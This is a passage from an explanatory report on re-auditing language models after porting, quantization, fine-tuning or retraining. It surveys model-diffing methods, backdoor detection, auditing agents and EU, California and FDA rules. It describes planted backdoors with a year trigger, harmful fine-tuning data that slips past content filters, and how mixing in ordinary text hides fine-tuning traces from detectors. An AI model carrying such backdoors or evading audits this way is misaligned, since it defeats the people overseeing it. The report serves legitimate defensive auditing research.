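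This approach can handle billions of weights because each rule holds for all values of a, b and c. EMERGE doesn't have to search the possible inputs or the patterns of active units, so its work depends mainly on the number of operations. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) applies similar reasoning to models that run on several processors. Splitting a matrix multiplication into parts and adding the results gives the same answer whatever the matrices contain. The rotation in QuaRot is also an exact identity, although EMERGE doesn't search for rotations.

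Further training is different because it changes the weights. The original and fine-tuned models can run on the same code, so their graphs match, but no general rule makes W equal to W + ΔW. An auditor should separately confirm that both implementations load identical weights, because EMERGE by default treats values as matching if they agree to within about 0.01, and fine-tuning often changes weights by less than that. If the weights are identical and the rules are correct, findings about the old model's outputs also apply to the converted one, apart from rounding. After further training, an auditor would have to bound the effect of ΔW on the outputs, which the verifiers described above have done only for far smaller networks.

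## Can equal outputs hide different mechanisms, and can the difference be found?

Two networks can give the same outputs by different steps, as the hand-built pair that returned the larger of two numbers did. Researchers have looked for similar cases in trained networks, most often using modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1.

### Two ways to add on a clock

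Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59. Many of these networks represent each number a as the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, where w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k. A network usually has several circles with different values of k.

The clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the two angles. This requires multiplication, which attention can provide:

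cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

The network then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points instead:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The second factor has half the required angle, so the network doubles the angle. ReLU units can do this approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The score for c becomes |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)), so it also depends on how far apart a and b are.

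On a twelve-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The clock algorithm adds these angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two positions, which is at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. Doubling that angle gives 30° again. But the pizza algorithm fails for numbers directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. Using several circles helps because different pairs are nearly opposite on each.

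Zhong and colleagues compared a network with ordinary attention to one whose attention was constant and so couldn't multiply. Both reached 100% accuracy. In the network with constant attention, the score for the correct answer depended strongly on a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. The ordinary network showed no such dependence. When they kept only one of the constant-attention network's circles, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

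### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) later disputed that these are different algorithms, arguing that both are versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. Under the exact theorem, a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each first-layer unit is active only for numbers that lie close together on one circle. Each circle groups the numbers differently, so combining a few circles singles out the correct answer.

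McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. They compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that carry out the same search algorithm with different data structures.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that the clock algorithm doesn't occur naturally in practice. They examined the sums going into the hidden units after attention. A typical unit receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where φ and ψ are learned constants. If φ = ψ, this equals

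(cos wa + cos wb) · cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) · sin φ

The unit then depends on a and b only through the two sums in brackets, which are twice the coordinates of the midpoint. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded a "clock" network and a "pizza" network that Zhong's team had published. In both, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation among units that shared a circle, and the points formed the disc of midpoints. So the "clock" network also used midpoints. They found the same similarity across hundreds of newly trained networks.

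This is good evidence that the two networks give their hidden units the same kind of information, but the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the output scores remain. Whether these are one algorithm or two therefore depends on how finely one describes the steps, as it did with Euclid's method. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling step in the pizza account by listing the hidden layer's outputs for every input, without explaining how the layer produces them. By Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, only 34% of their one-layer transformers used circles.

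### How many explanations fit one network?

The dispute over modular addition concerns two networks, but a single network can also have many explanations. For example, XOR returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is 1. A network could compute it as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". These methods have different intermediate steps, so looking inside the network might show which one it uses.

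Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on a network small enough for an exhaustive search, with two hidden layers of three units each. They followed two common research strategies.

The first strategy is to find a circuit, a part of the network that still computes XOR when everything else is deleted, and then give each unit in it a logical meaning such as AND or OR. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent sets of meanings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

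The other strategy starts with a proposed algorithm and looks for units that hold its intermediate values. To test a candidate, researchers replace those units' activations with the ones from a different input, make the same replacement in the algorithm, and check that both give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms this way. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network's units.

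As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

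All these networks are tiny compared with a language model, and nobody can exhaustively search a large network. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in larger networks, but say that someone would have to show why.

A network's "mechanism" therefore has a clear meaning only relative to a stated test, and several mechanisms may pass that test. Comparing explanations can thus be misleading, since one team could find "a or b, but not both" in an old model and another could find "a without b, or b without a" in a new one even if the two models are identical. It is safer to test the old model's explanation on the new model by repeating the same interventions. If these have the predicted effects, the old explanation fits the new model by the same test, although others may fit too. Otherwise, the units involved no longer play the same role.

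Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more optimistic in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that an explanation's fit to a model is well defined. But even if it is, many explanations can fit the same model equally well.

### Does the mechanism matter if the outputs agree?

An auditor might care about mechanisms because two models with different mechanisms can agree on familiar inputs but disagree on unfamiliar ones. For example, a digit classifier that uses colour and one that uses shape can agree while each digit keeps its usual colour, but they disagree once the colours change. An auditor who knows that retraining has switched a model from shape to colour can predict that it will fail on recoloured digits.

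Different mechanisms can also respond differently to later changes. When Zhong and colleagues kept only the three main circles in each of their two networks, the clock network's accuracy stayed at 100%, but the pizza network's fell to 91.4%. Compressing both networks this way would damage only the pizza network, even though both had passed the same test beforehand.

One can object that users only encounter outputs, so if two models agree on every input they can receive, a difference in their internal steps can't harm anyone. Méloux and colleagues describe a related pragmatic view that an explanation has to be useful for predicting or controlling a model but doesn't have to be the only correct one.

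The objection is convincing for modular addition, because there are only 3,481 possible inputs. One can check them all, and a network that gets every one right is reliable whatever its mechanism. Nobody can check every input that might reach a language model, so an auditor needs some evidence about the untested ones, and knowledge of the mechanism can provide it. The objection is still right that a changed mechanism is not in itself a fault.

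### How a crosscoder compares two models

Model diffing means looking for what training changed without fully explaining either model. Weight differences can give some clues, and a score such as CKA can show how similar two sets of activations are overall, but neither shows what a model does differently on real inputs. The crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, is one tool designed to find such differences.

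A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each will correspond to something recognisable, such as cooking or apologies. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models, and each feature has a direction in both. Training repeats these steps:

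1. Run the same text through both models and record the activations x from the old model and y from the new one.
2. Multiply each by its own encoder matrix and average the results: u = ½(E₁x + E₂y). This gives one number for each feature.
3. Keep the largest numbers and set the rest to zero. Call the result z.
4. Reconstruct both activations from z, using D₁z for the old model and D₂z for the new one.
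5. Adjust the four matrices to make the reconstructions more accurate.

Each feature has one column in D₁ and one in D₂. If the columns are about equally long, both models use the feature. If the old model's column has length 0.1 and the new model's has length 1.9, the new model's share of the total length is 1.9/2 = 0.95, and the feature is nearly specific to that model. Because each model has its own matrices, a crosscoder can still work after someone rotates one model's residual stream.

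### False differences and missed ones

Early crosscoders kept the number of active features small in a different way, by adding a penalty for each feature equal to its activation times the combined length of its two columns. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) showed that this penalty can make shared features look specific to one model.

One cause is shrinkage. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1, and its column for the old model should have length s. With a penalty of strength λ, training chooses the length d that minimises

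½(s − d)² + λd

The best choice is d = s − λ, or zero if s is smaller than λ. With s = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, the column shrinks to zero, so the feature looks new even though the old model already used it slightly.

The other cause is decoupling, in which the crosscoder stores one shared concept as two features, one for each model. A shared feature with two columns of length 1 has a penalty of 2, and two separate features with one column of length 1 each also have a total penalty of 2. Training therefore does not favor the shared version.

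A method called BatchTopK reduces both problems. It keeps a fixed number of the largest activations across a batch of inputs, as in step 3, and doesn't penalise their size, so small columns no longer shrink to zero. Storing a concept twice uses two of the kept activations when one would be enough.

A crosscoder can also miss real differences. Features that both models use all the time improve the reconstructions most, so they take up most of the crosscoder's capacity. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject may change the activations only slightly, and only on a few inputs, so a feature for that change does little to improve the reconstructions even if the change has a large effect on behaviour.

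### Subtracting one model's activations from the other's

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use a simpler approach that needs no dictionary. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, has four steps:

1. Run 10,000 ordinary texts, unrelated to the fine-tuning, through both models.
2. At a middle layer, subtract the old model's activations from the new model's for each of the first five tokens, and average each difference over all the texts.
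3. Translate the average differences into words by finding which tokens the model associates with them.
4. Add an average difference to the new model's activations as a steering vector and read what the model writes.

Subtraction makes sense only if the two models use the same coordinates, as a fine-tuned model and its parent usually do. Averaging across texts removes much of what is specific to each one and leaves any constant shift that fine-tuning added.

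Minder and colleagues tried this on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, and six had trained on harmful advice that caused emergent misalignment. Another six gave hints about a secret word in a game, and one had come to favor cats after training on lists of numbers. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the lens produced words such as "stocks", "options" and "investments", although the input texts had nothing to do with finance.

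They then gave the results to GPT-5 without telling it what the training had been about, and let it send five prompts to both models. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% without the lens, even with 50 prompts. With the lens, it also identified specific details for 30% of the models, compared with 1% without it. The lens still worked when Minder and colleagues compared fine-tuned chat models with the original pretrained models, which had no chat training. This could help an auditor who has only an older ancestor of the model.

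Minder and colleagues think a model trained on baking shows signs of it when reading unrelated text because it has overfit. If every training example is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by always leaning slightly towards baking. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference between the two models and replaced it with the corresponding part from the original model. All three models they tested got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

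Mixing ordinary text into the training data greatly weakens these traces. When Minder and colleagues mixed the two in equal amounts, GPT-5's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the general topic. In a small Llama model, adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts removed the traces, but the model learned the false facts less well. This side effect was much smaller in the other two models. A developer could therefore teach a model something false and leave little for this method to find.

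### A crosscoder designed to find small changes

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, changed the crosscoder so that common shared features couldn't crowd out small differences. They reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that differ between the models and add a term to the training objective:

‖(y − x) − (D₂ − D₁)z‖²

When calculating this term, they set the shared features in z to zero, so only the reserved features can account for the difference between the models. They also include each model's replies to ordinary prompts, because these are likely to differ where fine-tuning has changed the model's behaviour.

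They tested the Delta-Crosscoder on ten fine-tuned models of the same four kinds that Minder and colleagues had used. A method succeeded on a model if it found a feature that matched the fine-tuning and changed the relevant behaviour when used for steering. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. An earlier design that sets aside some features as shared succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five.

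In the misaligned models, Kassem and colleagues found two important features. Strengthening one made the models give more harmful advice, while weakening the other made them comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. Strengthening the first feature also made the original models misaligned. Fine-tuning had apparently made an existing direction easier to activate, so a feature can be labeled "specific to the fine-tuned model" even if the original model already had the capability.

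A method designed to find small differences might also find differences that don't exist. Kassem and colleagues checked for this by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Every reserved feature had a share between 0.492 and 0.506, which correctly indicates no difference. They included the fine-tuning data when training the crosscoder, and an outside auditor may not have that data, but they report that leaving it out didn't substantially change the results.

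### Looking for a backdoor

A backdoor is harder to find by averaging. If its trigger shifts the activations by a vector v and appears in a fraction q of the texts, it adds only qv to the average difference, so it adds nothing when no text contains the trigger.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares two other methods on SmolLM2-360M, a small language model. Kumar trained the model to write database code with a security hole when the prompt said the year was 2024, and safe code when it said 2023. One method was a crosscoder with the older penalty, and the other was a sparse autoencoder trained directly on the differences y − x. Kumar scored each method from 0 to 1 on how well its best single feature separated 500 prompts with the trigger from 2,000 without it.

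The difference-based method scored about 0.40 at all four layers tested, while the crosscoder scored below 0.03 in seven of eight tests and 0.235 in the other. The highest possible score was 0.40, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 prompts, or 125. Even a perfect feature could therefore flag only 125 of the 500 triggers, giving a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25, and a score of 2 × 1 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.40.

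The crosscoder's scores are suspiciously low. A feature that was active on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08, so the best of more than 30,000 features should have scored at least that high. This suggests a problem with the training or scoring, as well as any weakness in the method. Kumar trained on only 250,000 tokens, compared with about 200 million for the Delta-Crosscoder, and did not test a BatchTopK crosscoder.

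The more important limitation for an auditor is that Kumar used the trigger to choose the best feature. The experiment shows that the activation differences contain a clear signal of the backdoor when the trigger is present, but not that someone who had never seen the trigger could find that signal among thousands of other features.

### Models with different architectures

A company may also replace a vetted model with one that has a different architecture, which makes subtracting activations impossible. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, adapted the crosscoder for this case. They divide the dictionary into features that only the first model can use, features that only the second can use, and shared features. They also match up the two models' tokens, because the models may split the same text differently.

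They first tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. Their version found more of those 102 than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually also produced more false positives.

A comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B revealed a Qwen feature for supporting the Chinese Communist Party's account of events and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening or weakening the Qwen feature changed how Qwen answered questions about Tiananmen Square, but had almost no effect on Llama. The researchers also found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference they hadn't known to look for.

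Most features that the method assigned to one model didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied between training runs with the same settings. All three runs found the Communist Party feature, but only two found the one for American exceptionalism. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method as a first screening step and then testing anything it finds. In preliminary experiments, the method also had trouble comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, the comparison an auditor needs most often.

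### What is a diff that finds nothing worth?

The value of a negative result depends on how often the method misses a change that is really there. The experiments with planted changes give some idea:

| Method | Models tested | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with 50 prompts and no access to activations | 33 | 61% |
| Activation Difference Lens, no prompts | 33 | 18% |
| Activation Difference Lens, five prompts | 33 | 9% |
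| BatchTopK crosscoder | 10 | 50–60% |
| Crosscoder with designated shared features | 10 | 40% |
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 | 0% |

In the first three rows, a change counts as missed if GPT-5 didn't identify the broad purpose of the fine-tuning. In the last three, it counts as missed if the method found no feature that controlled the new behaviour.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that an update has introduced a hidden change of this kind, and uses a method that never raises false alarms. If the method misses 9% of changes and finds nothing, the remaining probability is

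0.2 × 0.09 / (0.2 × 0.09 + 0.8) ≈ 2%

If the method misses 60%, the probability falls only to 13%. The Delta-Crosscoder had no misses in ten tests, but ten tests are too few to show that it never misses. By the same calculation as for output tests with no disagreements, its true miss rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, which would leave a probability of about 6%.

These figures apply only if the real update resembles the planted changes, which were all narrow and often easy to find. Ordinary updates use more varied data. Minder and colleagues found that general chat training left few or no readable traces, even though it changes a model's behaviour a great deal. Their method could miss a large change from an update of that kind, so a negative result would hardly alter the auditor's estimate.

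An auditor with access to the training process can measure the miss rate more directly by planting a known change, such as a false fact or a backdoor. The auditor trains a copy of the old model on the same mixture of data as the real update, adds the change during that training, and gives the copy to someone who doesn't know what the change is. If that person can't find it, finding nothing in the real update is very weak evidence that nothing is there.

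## What must be checked again when a vetted model is changed?

The way a developer makes a new version of a model determines how many of an auditor's earlier findings still hold. The table covers four cases: an identical file, a model in a new form, a fine-tuned descendant and a model trained from scratch. Quantization has its own row because its rounding changes the function the model computes, whereas a correct port or rotation does not.

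| Change | Comparison that carries most weight | What carries over | What to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical file) | Cryptographic hash | Every finding about the model itself | Anything that depends on the surrounding software, settings or prompts |
| Ported to other software, or rotated | Proof that the change preserves the function, plus a check of outputs | Findings about outputs, and findings about coordinates once converted | The new software, especially on long or unusual inputs |
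| Quantized | Outputs of both versions on the same inputs | Findings that held by a wide margin, after a spot check | Refusals and other close decisions |
| Fine-tuned | New tests of behaviour, run on both versions | Very little without new evidence | Every finding about behaviour |
| Retrained or distilled from scratch | A full new evaluation | Test questions and scoring methods | Everything |

### The identical file

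A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of bits. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash. Two different files could share a hash, because there are more possible files than hashes, but the chance that two unrelated files match is about one in 10⁷⁷, and the function is designed to make deliberate matches infeasible too. So if the deployed file has the same hash that the auditor recorded for the vetted file, the two files are almost certainly identical. Findings about outputs, mechanisms and individual coordinates then all still apply, even for inputs that nobody tried.

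The match covers only the file, not the software that runs the model, the table that splits text into tokens, the sampling temperature or the standing instructions that a company puts before each conversation. An auditor can record those as well. Someone who uses a model on another company's servers can't compute a hash, and has to trust the company or run statistical tests on the replies. A version name is a poor substitute for a hash, since GPT-4.1's pattern of bias shifted in Facchini's audits while its dated name stayed the same.

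A changed hash does not show whether the function changed. Suppose an engineer edits three copies of Mistral-7B, correcting a typo in the first file's description, rotating the residual stream in the second, and setting a single critical weight to zero in the third. The first two copies still compute the original function, apart from rounding, but the third produces nonsense. All three hashes will differ from the original in about half of their bits, because a hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that the size of an edit does not affect how much the hash changes.

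Hashing each weight matrix separately is more informative. Suppose the token table and the first 20 layers have the same hashes as before, and only the later layers differ. Those 20 layers then produce the same activations as before for any text, so a monitor that reads layer 15 receives the same numbers. The monitor may predict the model's behaviour less well, though, because the later layers may now use those activations differently.

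### The same model in a new form

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, lists some changes that can't alter a model's behaviour. A developer can store the model in another format, run it on other chips or use a faster algorithm for the same calculation, as long as the results stay identical.

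An auditor has to check that last condition. Zhan and colleagues point out that bugs in a ported model often produce wrong numbers without causing a crash. The strongest evidence is a proof that the two implementations perform equivalent operations on identical weights. Without one, the auditor can compare both versions' next-token scores. The prompts should include long ones and exercise every feature the service uses. If the scores differ no more than they do between two runs of the vetted version on different hardware, the differences are probably due to rounding.

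If the port or rotation passes, findings about outputs still hold. Steering vectors, adapters and monitors that refer to particular coordinates need converting before reuse. Tools that read weights directly may give different results on the new file even though the function is the same.

Quantization needs more testing. Pacchiardi and colleagues group it with fine-tuning and pruning as a change that affects behaviour. Quantization is most likely to flip an answer when the model was nearly undecided, so the auditor should test close decisions first. For example, a request that the vetted model refused in 60 of 100 samples is more likely to get through after quantization than one it refused in all 100.

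### A fine-tuned descendant

A fine-tuned model can behave very differently from its parent even when their weights are nearly the same. Weight differences, activation scores and model diffing can help testers decide where to look, but findings about behaviour require new behavioural tests. Running both versions on the same inputs shows which answers changed.

Could a developer guarantee in advance that a certain amount of fine-tuning can change behaviour only so much? Pacchiardi and colleagues considered this. They knew of no technique that could provide such a bound and doubted that one would appear soon. They propose measuring the change afterwards. Their preferred measure starts with a capability profile, which gives the model a level in each of four cognitive domains according to how difficult a task it can handle. The distance between two profiles is the sum of the absolute differences:

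d = Σ |old levelᵢ − new levelᵢ|

If the levels go from (3, 4, 2, 5) to (3, 4, 3, 4.5), the distance is 1.5. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this distance to a comparison of individual answers because it reflects broad changes and depends less on which benchmark the tester chose. They leave the threshold for calling a model "new" to policymakers.

Measuring distance only by capabilities is a serious weakness for a safety audit. A model that no longer refuses any request but keeps all its knowledge has a distance of zero from its parent. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's propensities, and hence its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave measuring propensities to future work.

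Because small changes accumulate, the auditor should also compare each new version with the vetted one and not just with its immediate predecessor.

### A model retrained or distilled from scratch

When training starts from new random weights, the old weights can't be used to predict the new model's behaviour. In distillation, a model learns to imitate another model's outputs, and the two agree closely on the inputs used for training. If those inputs contained no dangerous requests, however, the new model may never have learned to refuse them.

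A developer has to test the particular model it will release, even if other models trained with the same recipe have passed. Models that differ only in their random seed can behave very differently on unusual inputs, as Ding and colleagues' BERT models did. If five models from one recipe all pass a safety test, as many as 45% of models from that recipe could still fail it, at 95% confidence.

Auditors can still reuse the earlier audit's questions and scoring methods, and the old model's failures are a sensible place to start. Facts about the training data also remain true if the developer uses the same data again, but knowing that the developer removed certain documents, for example, doesn't show what the new model can do.

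### Agents that audit fine-tuning jobs

Companies that let customers fine-tune models on their servers have too many new versions to examine by hand. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tried using an AI agent, a language model that can use software tools. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, question the model from before and after fine-tuning, and write code. It could also run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either in its standard form or adapted to something suspicious in the data. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

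The test used eight harmful jobs and five benign ones, with 20 audits of each. The harmful jobs were hard to spot because their training examples got past ordinary content filters. Egler and colleagues set the cut-off to allow false alarms in 1% of audits of benign jobs. The table shows the share of audits that caught a harmful job at that cut-off.

| What the agent could use | Detection rate |
|---|---|
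| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| Standard benchmark | 19.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% |
| Training data, questions and standard benchmark | 35.6% |
| Training data, questions and adapted benchmark | 47.7% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

Questions alone were almost useless for identifying the harmful models, because many of them looked fairly safe until someone tested them in the way their training data suggested. An auditor without that data is therefore at a great disadvantage.

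Repeating the audit also helped. In another set-up, ten agents audited a job separately, and one more agent read their conclusions, could check their transcripts, and gave the final score. When no false alarms were allowed, this set-up caught 49.4% of harmful jobs using only the training data and questions, while a single agent with the same tools caught 5.6%.

The false-alarm rates are less precise than they look because they come from only 100 audits of benign jobs, so 1% means one audit. Even with no false alarms in 100 audits, the true rate could be about 3%, or higher still because the audits covered only five jobs. Some high scores for benign jobs were also reasonable. For example, a model fine-tuned on a language with little training data had occasionally stopped refusing harmful requests, although its answers weren't very useful.

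Even a 1% false-alarm rate would be a burden at scale. If 100 of 100,000 jobs are harmful, the agent with all its tools would catch about 56 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only one flagged job in 19 would be harmful. A clean report is also only modest evidence that a job is harmless. If an auditor starts with a 20% estimate that a job is harmful, a clean report lowers it to about 10%. Egler and colleagues say that attackers could still frequently evade the detector.

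### A worked audit

Suppose an audit found that a language model refuses requests for help with making weapons, shows no known backdoor, and stays below a threshold for dangerous capability. A company then fine-tunes the model on 20,000 customer-service conversations, or about 10 million tokens.

The finding about refusals needs a complete retest. Harmless training data can weaken refusals, and customer-service conversations could plausibly do so because nearly every example shows the assistant helping. Seth and colleagues consider a single safety benchmark an unreliable summary, so their software averages refusal rates over seven. The company should also look at the individual results. If six benchmarks hold steady and one falls from 95% to 60%, the average drops by only five points. The software also counts refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming, because otherwise a model that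 refused everything would look perfectly safe.

The company should send the same weapons requests to both versions and count how often the old one refuses and the new one complies. If this never happens in 3,000 independent requests, the rate is probably below 0.1% for requests of that kind. The tests should include the instructions and long conversations the product will have in real use, even if the original audit used short prompts.

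"No known backdoor" was a limited finding from the start. It meant that the auditors had looked for backdoors in certain ways and found none. Fine-tuning may not remove one that they missed, since Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that backdoors can survive safety training. It can also add one, particularly if outsiders wrote some of the conversations. To renew the finding, the company has to:

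- try every trigger from the original audit on the new model;
- find out who could have added or edited training conversations;
- have a person or an auditing agent read the data and test any suspicious pattern on both versions;
- compare the two models' internals with a method whose miss rate it has measured on planted changes.

If the company finds no backdoor, it can again report that it knows of none. It should state which methods it used and how often each one misses a backdoor.

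The capability finding is the most likely to still hold after the update. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them. Conversations about late parcels are also unlikely to teach a model much about weapons. How much to retest depends on how far below the threshold the vetted model scored. Suppose the threshold is 50% on a set of 200 expert tasks. If the model scored 20%, the update would have to add 30 points, and repeating a sample of the tasks is probably enough. If it scored 46%, the 95% confidence interval ran from about 39% to 53%, which includes the threshold. The original finding was therefore already in doubt, and the company should repeat the whole test.

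The company also has to know why the old score was low. If the vetted model refused many of the tasks, a changed model that refuses less could score higher without having gained any skill. The old score would be much better evidence if the original testers had measured it on a copy with its refusals removed. If the customer-service product gives the model new tools, such as web search or the ability to run code, the company should repeat the capability test with those tools available.

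### When do the rules require a new check?

Regulators have to specify which changes to a model create new duties, and they can do so by measuring training effort, intended use or behaviour. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the EU's approach. Enforcement has begun, and the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

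What must be checked depends heavily on who changes the model. If the original provider does, the European Commission (2025) counts everything after the start of the main pretraining run as the same model. Two versions can therefore legally be the same model even if they compute different functions. If the model poses what the law calls systemic risk, the provider must still assess that risk throughout the model's life, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions.

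Another company that modifies the model becomes its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. That standard is mostly about behaviour, but the indicative test for it is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model.

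The customer-service company would fall far below this threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of data. If the original model trained on 15 trillion tokens, fine-tuning all its weights on 10 million tokens would use less than a millionth of the original compute. Reaching the threshold would take about 5 trillion tokens. Quantization can't reach it either, because it needs little or no training.

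Falling below the threshold does not show whether the old safety findings still hold. The threshold determines who takes on a provider's duties, not whether a model is safe. One advantage is that a company can calculate its compute before it starts. The Commission also says that its approach may change.

The AI Act uses a different test for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. As Pacchiardi and colleagues explain, a change is a substantial modification if the provider didn't foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Using a customer-service model to screen applicants would alter its purpose without changing its weights. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to determine.

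California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a developer of frontier models must publish a transparency report before deploying a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law firm ZwillGen says the report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. From the phrase "substantially modified version" alone, a developer can't tell whether "substantially" refers to effort, use or behaviour.

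Developers have some room to decide what to recheck when a model changes. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) lists among the framework's contents the criteria that would trigger updates and required disclosures. An auditor should check what those criteria measure. A trigger based on compute, or only on capability scores, would miss a short fine-tuning run that weakens refusals.

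The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, comes closest to measuring behaviour. Its current guidance on AI software is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The FDA (2024) said when it announced the previous version that such a plan describes the changes a manufacturer intends to make and how it will develop, validate and implement them. If the FDA authorises the plan with the original application, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024).

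For example, the maker of a program that finds fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner and release the result only if it still finds 95% of the fractures in a fixed test set. Such a plan works because everyone can agree beforehand on what the program should do. The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning, but Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that developers can foresee the effects of training on data they haven't seen.

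A plan of this kind doesn't require such foresight if it lists tests rather than expected results. Before fine-tuning, the customer-service company could write down which refusal, backdoor and capability tests the new model must pass, and which results would stop its release.
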